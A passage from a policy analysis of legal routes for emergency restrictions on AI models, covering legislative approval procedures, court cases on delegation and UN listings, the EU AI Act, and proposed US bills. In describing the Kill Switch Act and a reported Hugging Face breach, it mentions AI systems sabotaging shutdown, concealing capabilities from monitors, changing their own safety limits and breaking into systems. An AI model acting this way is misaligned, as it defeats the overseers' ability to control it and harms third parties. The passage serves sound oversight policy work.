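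The base closure process is probably the closest American parallel to acting by default on the advice of an expert body. Its rule against amendments would be just as useful for AI, since members from a district with a large developer would otherwise try to exempt its model. But waiting 45 days did little harm because closing a base takes years, whereas an AI order would have to take effect before the vote. The president could also veto a resolution of disapproval, and was likely to do so after just approving the list.

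Under trade promotion authority, by contrast, nothing changes unless Congress votes in favour. Congress sets objectives for a trade negotiation and requires the president to consult it during the talks. In return, it promises to vote on the bill that carries out the agreement within 90 session days, with no amendments and no Senate filibuster. Congress gives up amendments because other governments would be reluctant to make their final concessions if it could reopen the deal. The procedure would suit a treaty that founded an AI body, or a permanent change to the body's rules. It is too slow for an emergency order unless Congress shortens the deadline to days.

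Neither chamber can fully guarantee a vote, because each can change its own procedure. The National Emergencies Act includes a passage to this effect, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. A procedural measure would also have barred the House from voting on the Canadian tariffs until August 2026, but three Republicans helped to defeat it, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

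This weakness matters much less when an order expires unless members approve it. If the leaders of either chamber prevent a vote, the order lapses, so a government that wants to keep the order has a strong reason to allow the vote.

| Law or proposal | Deadline for the first vote | How long the measure can then last | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | 7 days after ministers lay the regulations | 30 days from when ministers made them | It ends |
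| Urgent regulations under the 1984 health Act (UK) | 28 days, leaving out longer recesses | No automatic expiry | It ends |
| Section 37 of the constitution (South Africa) | 21 days | Up to three months per extension, with 60 percent needed from the second | It ends |
| Ackerman's proposal | One week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | Two or three months, then two months at a time with rising majorities | It ends |
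| National Emergencies Act (US) | None | One year, renewable by the president | It continues if the president renews it |
| Base closure law of 1990 (US) | 45 days to disapprove | Permanent | It goes ahead |

### How often legislators have stopped anything

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Congress has ended only one of these emergencies by resolution, the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution, so Congress did not have to override a veto. Congress also voted in 2019 to end the emergency on the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and an attempt to override him failed, according to Kommersant.

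Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because four emergencies had outlived their purpose. Fifty years later, in early 2026, The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 in effect. Of these, 25 had lasted ten years or longer, according to Brennan Center figures in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. The oldest, over Iranian government property, dates from 1979.

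The count somewhat exaggerates the problem. Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, which many members of Congress want to keep, and presidents need a declared emergency to use the main sanctions statute. But the one-year expiry has done very little, because the president can extend an emergency by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center records one emergency, over Russian uranium, that expired under this rule in 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a new one with practically the same effect. Four others seem to have been neither renewed nor formally ended.

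The six-monthly reviews have been no more effective. The Act, as published by govinfo, requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote", but not to hold one. According to Truthout, earlier reports found no evidence that Congress had properly carried out the reviews for the 2001 emergency.

Congress blocked none of the five base closure lists between 1988 and 2005, although members from affected districts objected strongly. Congress had designed the process to make blocking difficult, so its record is not the same kind of failure of control. It kept the power to decide whether there would be another round, and after 2005 it refused the Defense Department's repeated requests for one.

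The British Parliament almost never rejects delegated legislation either. The Commons last rejected a statutory instrument, the usual form of such legislation, in 1979. The Lords are freer to vote against the government, and in 1968 they rejected an order that enforced UN sanctions against Southern Rhodesia, but ministers made a nearly identical order and the Lords approved it a month later. Parliament also approved all eight updates to the money laundering list.

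The votes may still be useful even if governments rarely lose them, since ministers may drop or soften an order that they expect to be defeated. Ackerman similarly predicted that presidents would act more cautiously if they expected renewal to be difficult. But a British government with a majority in the Commons seldom expects to lose, so a vote on an AI order within seven days would mainly make a minister defend the evidence in public while the company could still recover its customers. In Washington, where the president's party often lacks a secure majority, a rule that orders expire unless Congress approves them could end some of them.

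## Where do constitutions set the limits?

A discretionary power to restrict AI models on an international body's recommendation would probably survive a constitutional challenge in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Germany, if the statute named the permitted measures and gave companies a prompt hearing. Giving the recommendations automatic legal force is riskier, especially in the United States and Germany. No court appears to have ruled on such a law for AI, so these forecasts are inferred from cases about telephone subsidies, tariffs, pesticides and terrorist financing.

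The cases raise three questions: how much power a legislature may give its executive, whether a foreign body's later decisions may set duties for people at home, and what hearing the state owes to anyone an order harms. A law that satisfies the courts on one question can still fail on another. British ministers copied a UN list faithfully into domestic law, but the Supreme Court quashed the provision because the people on the list could not challenge their listing in court.

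### What Congress may give to the president

The non-delegation principle follows from the US Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may still let officials work out how to apply a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the leading recent US Supreme Court case, Congress must make clear the general policy officials are to pursue and the boundaries of their authority. It must also give more guidance for a power that could affect the whole economy than for a technical matter such as defining a country grain elevator.

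The test is easy to pass, and only two statutes have failed it, both in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

The 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidises communications services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes carriers pay a share of their revenue into the fund and sets that share every quarter. Congress had put no cap on the payments, but six of the nine justices upheld the statute because the FCC may raise only what is "sufficient" for the programmes, and the services must be essential, affordable and already in wide use. They also accepted that these services could change over time, since a fixed definition would soon become obsolete.

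An AI statute could likewise let the range of covered models change with the technology, as long as the criteria stayed the same. Officials would have a usable boundary if the law covered models that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, but much less guidance if it covered models "contrary to the public interest" and did not define the phrase elsewhere.

The second half of the judgment is more relevant to recommendations. A private company estimates the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses those figures to set the rate. The challengers argued that the FCC had unlawfully handed its power to this company. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it had upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose prices for an agency to approve, reject or change. The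 Court followed the 1940 case, holding it was enough that the private recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

By the same reasoning, an American official could approve every recommendation from an AI body without making the arrangement unlawful. The Court also rejected the argument that a broad grant of power and reliance on outside advice, each lawful alone, become unlawful when combined. An AI company would otherwise probably have made that argument.

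The Court treated the FCC's final say as critical, and officials with a discretionary power would also keep the final say. This would weaken any objection from the company that the FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and can overrule it, whereas an international AI body would answer to many governments.

American drafters should be more careful with a suspension that takes effect unless an official stops it within 48 hours. The FCC's rules contain a similar-looking clause, under which the quarterly rate is "deemed approved" after 14 days. The Court accepted the clause because the FCC had reviewed the figures and set the rate before the 14 days began. If an AI recommendation took effect simply because no official objected, no American official would have made that earlier decision. Requiring an official's signature would avoid the problem and need not take long.

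### Emergency wording after the tariff case

US Supreme Court justices seem to be losing interest in a stricter non-delegation rule, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The blog suggests that they have found other ways to restrain agencies, including the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to read vague wording as granting a power of great economic or political importance.

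The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) gives the president powers over imports and other dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad. It defines these powers with nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit". President Trump used the act to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it.

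The Court left the Act in force. It reasoned that Congress would have named a power as distinct as imposing tariffs if it had meant to grant it, as it had in other tariff laws. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine and saw no reason to exempt emergency statutes from it. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. That division does little to help the government, because in 2023 a majority of the Court had already rejected a very similar argument for exempting emergency laws. It refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt.

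An AI law that let the president "regulate" dangerous models would therefore very likely be constitutional, but courts might read it narrowly. It would probably allow the president to suspend public access to a model, but not to impose a levy on computing power. A company could dispute whether the law required it to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Congress could prevent these disputes by naming each measure the president may take.

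A drastic order may be safer in court than a mild one. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* reports the dissenting justices' complaint that nobody disputed the president's power to block all imports from a country, yet he could not take the "far more modest step" of taxing them. By analogy, a court might accept a complete suspension under a general power to prohibit but reject a fee for continued access.

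Some of the majority's reasoning depended on Congress's special control over taxes, and an order to stop offering a model is not a tax. But the Court has used similar reasoning outside taxation, for example when it refused to let a workplace safety agency require vaccination for 84 million Americans under a general power to ensure safe working conditions. A company whose model has tens of millions of users would surely cite that case.

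The older tariff laws that Roberts contrasted with the 1977 Act limit the president more strictly. One caps a temporary import surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days. Another requires an investigation by an expert commission, public hearings and a report before the president acts. Public hearings would take too long in an AI emergency, but Congress could still set a maximum duration and require a written finding.

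Winning such a case can also take a long time. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but stays kept them in effect until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An AI company might win in two courts and still have its model suspended for most of a year. A statute could reduce that risk by setting a short deadline for the courts to decide.

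### Can a treaty body change American law?

The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered this question in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end the production and use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries by 2005, except for uses they accepted as critical. In March 2004, they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, including up to 7,659 tonnes of new production. Each country was also supposed to take its existing stocks into account.

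The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the year's allowance for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to comply with the Protocol and that the parties' later decisions therefore limited what the agency could permit.

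The court disagreed. It compared the decisions to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour that diplomats later agreed on under an imaginary treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. Nobody would think that such an agreement had changed American law. Treating it as law would mean either that Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or that governments could amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided ruling on whether the Constitution allows either by reading the statute as creating only a political commitment.

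Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted at the time that this suggestion of a constitutional problem attracted more attention than the result. The ruling is narrow. The court said that such agreements are not law "without congressional action", and Judge Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the Protocol did not make these decisions binding in domestic courts.

Congress had legislated on other parts of the Protocol. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include the parties' later adjustments, but for methyl bromide Congress told the EPA to follow the timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998 and not to go further. Neither provision was in dispute, so the court did not rule on either.

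An AI statute could adopt the body's future decisions in similarly clear words. Judges could then no longer treat those decisions as political commitments, and would have to decide the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided. Automatic updates to a reporting threshold, within a range fixed by Congress, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. If a particular company's model were suspended because it appeared on an international list, with no American decision, a court would probably strike the mechanism down or find a way to read it as advisory.

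The right to a hearing should cause fewer difficulties. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process, which normally means a hearing beforehand. But in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop mining that endangered the public, because the operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A suspended AI company could argue that a capability test is weaker evidence of danger than a visibly unsafe mine. Congress could answer this by requiring the government to disclose the test results and hear the company within days.

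### *Ahmed* and the limits of a general power

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for giving ministers too much power, but they can decide how much power Parliament meant to give and quash an order that goes beyond it. The main example involving international decisions is the UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty’s Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010).

The UN Security Council had required states to freeze the assets of terrorists, and a committee kept a list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida or the Taliban. In 2006, British ministers applied these measures through two orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which allows whatever provision appears "necessary or expedient". The Terrorism Order let the Treasury freeze a person's assets on reasonable suspicion. The Al-Qaida and Taliban Order automatically froze the assets of everyone on the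 UN list.

Five men challenged the orders. On 13 December 2006 the Treasury told one of them, Mohammed al-Ghabra, that he could no longer use his own money and that it could not give him further details of the reasons. A few days later he learned that he was also on the UN list, at Britain's request. Another, Hani Youssef, was on the list at the request of a country that the UN did not identify. The British government was trying to have him removed, but its own order kept his assets frozen in the meantime. Automatic incorporation could similarly oblige a government to suspend an AI model that it believed was safe.

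According to MacDonald's *Case Comment* (2010), this was the first appeal heard by the new Supreme Court, which had chosen it for its constitutional importance. On 27 January 2010 the justices unanimously quashed the Terrorism Order. Under the principle of legality, courts do not read general words in a statute as permission to override fundamental rights. The Security Council's resolutions had not called for freezing assets on suspicion, so the Treasury had interfered with those rights more than the UN required.

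Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, added that the courts had to examine such drastic orders carefully because Parliament did not. He read the 1946 debates and found that members had discussed sanctions against aggressive states, but that nobody had suggested ministers would use the power against British citizens.

The justices also voted six to one to quash article 3(1)(b) of the Al-Qaida and Taliban Order, which gave the UN list automatic effect in Britain. The provision went no further than the UN required, but it failed because people on the list could not challenge their listing before an independent judge. Lord Brown, dissenting, thought this unfairness was unavoidable if Britain was to carry out the resolutions, and that an Act of Parliament would have had the same fault.

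The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to delay the effect of its judgment by up to eight weeks so that banks would not release the money before Parliament could legislate. On 4 February the Court refused, again by six to one. The quashed provisions had never been valid, and most of the justices did not want to suggest that those provisions were still law. Lord Hope would have allowed the delay because money that reached terrorists could do irreversible harm. If a court quashed an AI order with immediate effect, as in this case, the company could restore its model that day, however dangerous it was.

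Parliament responded with the Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010, which became law on 10 February, 14 days after the first judgment. The Act treated the terrorism orders as valid until the end of the year. Listed people's assets stayed frozen under a directly applicable EU regulation, and ministers later restored the British penalties with new regulations.

In December a permanent statute, the Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010, replaced the temporary one. The Treasury could now freeze a person's assets on reasonable suspicion for only 30 days. To continue the freeze for up to a year, it had to reasonably believe that the person was or had been involved in terrorism, and consider the freeze necessary to protect the public. The person could appeal to a court. A similar rule would work well for AI, since officials could suspend a model on early evidence and would then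 have a month to complete more reliable tests.

Courts would probably uphold a British power to act on an international AI body's recommendations if Parliament avoided the general wording of the United Nations Act 1946. Under Lord Hope's test, an order could restrict rights only as far as the Security Council required. Because recommendations are not binding, that test would leave ministers with almost no room to act. Parliament itself would have to specify the measures, the standard of evidence and the right of appeal. Judges might interpret the power somewhat more broadly when it is used against a company than against a person left without access to money, but the European Convention on Human Rights also protects companies' property.

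Automatic incorporation could also survive a court challenge if Parliament expressly provided for it, as it did for the Financial Action Task Force's lists. If an Act automatically suspended listed AI models, a court could declare it incompatible with human rights but could not quash it. If ministers instead imposed automatic suspension through regulations made under a vaguer power, a court could quash the regulations, as in *Ahmed*. The Act should therefore let a listed company challenge the evidence in a British court, and let that court lift the suspension in Britain even if the international body disagreed.

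### *Kadi* and the UN Ombudsperson

EU courts dealt with the same UN list in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN listed him in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets under regulations that followed the list. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it could hardly review such a regulation, because doing so would mean indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decisions.

The European Court of Justice reversed this in September 2008. It held that a duty to the UN does not exempt an EU measure from the EU's own fundamental rights. The EU had given Kadi neither reasons nor a hearing, so the Court annulled the regulation as it applied to him. Unlike the British court, it left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

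The European Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in July 2013. It held that the EU had to support at least one sufficiently detailed reason with evidence and had not done so. The UN had removed him from its list in October 2012.

An AI recommendation could easily cause the same problem. If an American institute found the danger and shared only its conclusion, the Commission might be unable to defend a European order in court. Any agreement setting up an AI body should therefore entitle governments to the evidence behind a recommendation, including a version that their judges can see. In the 2008 judgment, however, the Court accepted that the EU did not have to warn a person before first freezing his assets, because he could have moved the money.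 A government could make a similar argument if advance notice would let a developer distribute copies of a dangerous model.

Partly in response to such litigation, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list in December 2009. The Ombudsperson examines a listed person's request for removal, gathers information from governments and reports to the UN committee. At first the committee could disregard the report. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

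In 2013 the Court of Justice still did not consider this procedure a substitute for a court. An AI body with its own appeals panel would probably make fewer mistakes, which would help governments defend its recommendations. But European companies would still need access to a European court.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the legislature delegate power to the Commission, but does not let it delegate the essential elements of a subject. The law delegating the power must define its objectives, content, scope and duration. Such a law would probably satisfy these rules if it defined the AI models the Commission could restrict, listed the measures the Commission could use, and required a hearing immediately after any restriction.

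EU law has also incorporated an outside body's recommendations automatically. Recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine are not binding in themselves, but EU wine rules incorporated some of them. In *Germany v Council* (2014), the Court of Justice concluded that these recommendations had legal effects, so the EU could adopt a common position before its member states voted on them. In a 2022 case about cigarette testing, the Court accepted a reference to privately published technical standards, but held that authorities could not enforce them against the general public unless they were officially published. Automatically incorporating an AI testing standard could therefore work if the EU published each version. Automatically suspending a named company's model would be much harder to reconcile with *Kadi*.

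### Article 80 of the German Basic Law

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, is the most explicit about delegation. Its drafters wanted to prevent another Enabling Act, the 1933 law that had let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Article 80 allows a statute to authorise the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to make regulations, but the statute must specify the "content, purpose and scope" of the power. Each regulation must state its legal basis. The Federal Constitutional Court also requires parliament itself to decide questions essential to fundamental rights.

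A German copy of the United Nations Act 1946 would almost certainly be unconstitutional, because "necessary or expedient" does not specify what an order may contain. A narrower discretionary power should be allowed. In November 2020, during the pandemic, the German parliament added a list of permitted restrictions to the infection law after lawyers and courts had doubted whether its general clause was enough. The amendment also made a WHO emergency declaration, together with a threat that the disease would enter Germany, one ground for finding a national epidemic emergency, but parliament still had to make that finding. An AI law could use the international body's recommendation in the same way, although it would need another procedure for cases where parliament could not meet in time.

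Automatic incorporation has a more basic problem, because Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law does not allow parliament to delegate to an international body. Article 24 lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute. That might support a treaty body with binding powers, but it fits poorly with one that only makes recommendations. German statutes can refer to outside rules that change over time, but the Constitutional Court applies stricter limits where fundamental rights are at stake. It would probably accept a reference to a technical method for measuring computing power, but not one to a list of forbidden models.

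Criminal penalties make advance authorisation harder still. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a penalty clause in a beef-labelling law that punished breaches of EU rules but left a ministry to decide which breaches were crimes. In 2020 it upheld a comparable clause in food law that described the offences more precisely. A German AI law could reduce the risk by limiting the crime to disobeying a published order from a minister, so that a developer could not go to prison merely because an international list changed.

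## Which AI laws and bills already contain emergency powers?

In the European Union, a panel of scientists can warn regulators about a dangerous AI model, and the European Commission can then investigate and require the developer to withdraw it. The United States and the United Kingdom have no law written for this purpose. Two bills before the US Congress would let a cabinet secretary order an AI company to suspend a model, and the British government has rejected a proposal to give ministers a similar power.

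None of these laws and proposals appears to give a role to an international AI body. Officials acting under the EU law or either American bill could still use such a body's finding as evidence, but they would have to reach their own conclusion before making an order.

### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, chosen by the Commission, to advise on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, but the panel does not have to prove the model is dangerous.

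The Commission can then act in stages:

1. It informs the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may ask the developer for documents and information.
2. After consulting the Board, it may evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it may request that the developer reduce the risk.
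4. Where necessary, it may request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for these measures up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to do anything, and the Act sets no deadline for a response. The Commission can also open an evaluation without an alert. Developers normally have at least ten working days to comment before the Commission takes a measure against them, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear from them promptly afterwards.

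Only the panel can send a qualified alert, but it could treat an international AI body's finding as its reason to suspect a risk, and the Commission could use the same finding to decide what to test. This would slow the response somewhat, but the Commission would probably have its own test results by the time a company challenged the measure. After the *Kadi* judgments, it would need evidence of this kind to defend a restriction in court.

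The main gap concerns unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's power to withdraw a model therefore does not clearly allow it to stop a training run or an internal test.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud market prices, and if the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these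 definitions annually.

Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if the system does any of the following outside structured testing:

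- It sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

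All four of these require that something has already happened, though only the second requires any harm. If an international body warned that a newly released model could break into computer networks without human help, Homeland Security could not shut the model down because of that warning, since no incident would have occurred yet.

The bill also excludes what a model does in a structured test, which is a problem because an international body or testing institute would probably discover most dangers by testing models. The bill may not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations and involved an unreleased model. Anadolu Agency likewise described it as a warning of what could happen elsewhere, not necessarily as an incident that would have activated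 the law. The government could argue that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test, but the bill does not settle this.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials can then inspect its systems to check. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order.

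A company that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. If the company only just meets the revenue test, 25 days of penalties could equal its annual revenue from the model. Other breaches carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require Congress to approve them. The Secretary must report each order to Congress but has no deadline for doing so.

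### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts), lets the government act before anything has gone wrong. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft superintelligence treaties. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of such a model if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

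The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that, in that incident, the model provide help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

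The Secretary can make an order in two steps. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company should first get notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot repeat it on substantially the same facts.

A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding with its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them to the model and include the results. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Presidents face a less demanding standard when they renew a national emergency. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days but does not vote on it.

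The company has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The department must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, give the company all the information the Secretary relied on, and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A company that wilfully defies an order risks criminal penalties, and individuals could go to prison for up to ten years. The civil penalty is up to $10 million a day.

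Access to the courts is much more limited. Except for constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has made a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, it seems that a model could be off the market for 45 days without a judge examining the evidence, even if the order was a mistake.

The Commerce Department could use an international body's warning as evidence for either kind of order. A provisional order would work well because it would give officials up to 45 days to test the claim themselves. But the company could demand to see the evidence at its hearing, so the department, like the European Commission, would need the body's evidence as well as its conclusion.

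The bill already contains a procedure for expert warnings. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed auditor with continuous access to their records. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an auditor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an order but need not make one. Congress could give an international body the same right of referral with a short amendment. Giving the body access comparable to an auditor's would be harder, but without it the body would have to rely on published models and whatever governments shared.

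The FRONTIER Act would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other law, including one on international recommendations, could authorise such action only if it referred expressly to this section of the Act. This would stop the government from using an older statute to avoid the bill's time limits, as ministers did in Britain and South Africa during the pandemic. But officials could still use another statute if they gave a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign buyers.

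The FRONTIER Act would also not let the government enforce a computing threshold set by treaty. The Commerce Department may raise the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not lower it, and a change takes at least 180 days to come into force. If an international body cut its limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> overnight, the bill would give American officials no power over the companies affected.

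### Vague triggers and possible misuse

Opponents of the Kill Switch Act can fairly object that its triggers are very wide. A model that deletes a file it should have kept could be said to pursue a goal nobody intended, and the bill does not require the consequences to be serious. To apply the phrase "concealment of a capability, intention, or action", officials would have to tell what a model intended, which researchers find difficult. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company for political reasons could probably find a covered incident in the records of any widely used model, and then leave the order in place indefinitely.

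The sponsors argue that the present situation is worse. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and Moran argues that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. The bill provides some protection by requiring orders to be proportionate and allowing courts to review them. Without a law written for this purpose, officials may also use one written for another, as the Commerce Department did when it briefly applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

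This answers the objection to having a power at all, but not the one to its wording. Congress could limit the broadest trigger to cases with serious consequences and set an expiry date without weakening the response to a real emergency. A court could enforce the proportionality requirement, but its judgment may come too late to help the company.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger looks narrower. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that companies would have to report several kinds of incident that caused no harm, while the government could act only on large events. If a model escaped from a test environment, the company would probably have to report it as a loss of control, but Commerce could restrict the model only if it also found a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars' damage.

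An imminent catastrophic risk is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which covers a risk that already exists even if the harm is not imminent. If a model can give an amateur useful help with a biological weapon, the risk is arguably present from the day of release, even if nobody is planning an attack. This reading would let Commerce act early on a test result, as a government responding to an international warning would need to do. It would also give the Secretary a plausible case against many advanced models. The requirement to disclose evidence and the ban on repeating provisional orders would do more to prevent misuse than the word "imminent".

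### A ban instead of an emergency power

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

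An emergency power matters less under such a law, because a developer cannot release a model without approval. A warning would mainly affect whether the department approves a system or treats it as banned. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for an expert board to advise the department, and the board could presumably consider an international body's findings. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the summary does not mention any procedure for carrying out decisions made under them.

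The bill's scope would depend on how it defines superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. Their summary covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A company could argue that today's best models don't meet the second description, but it would be harder to argue that they don't meet the first. Since individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", courts would probably insist on a precise definition in the bill itself.

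### Prospects in Congress

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. They disagree mainly about state laws. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting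 duties on developers, while Trahan's version would override only weaker state rules. Lieu also opposes preventing states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones.

These state laws cannot replace an emergency power. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It lets the state seek fines but does not let an official order a shutdown.

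The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes some legislation more likely. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. But the Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end a Senate debate, and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, although he might be more open to a power that his own cabinet would exercise.

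### Britain's dispute over a shutdown power

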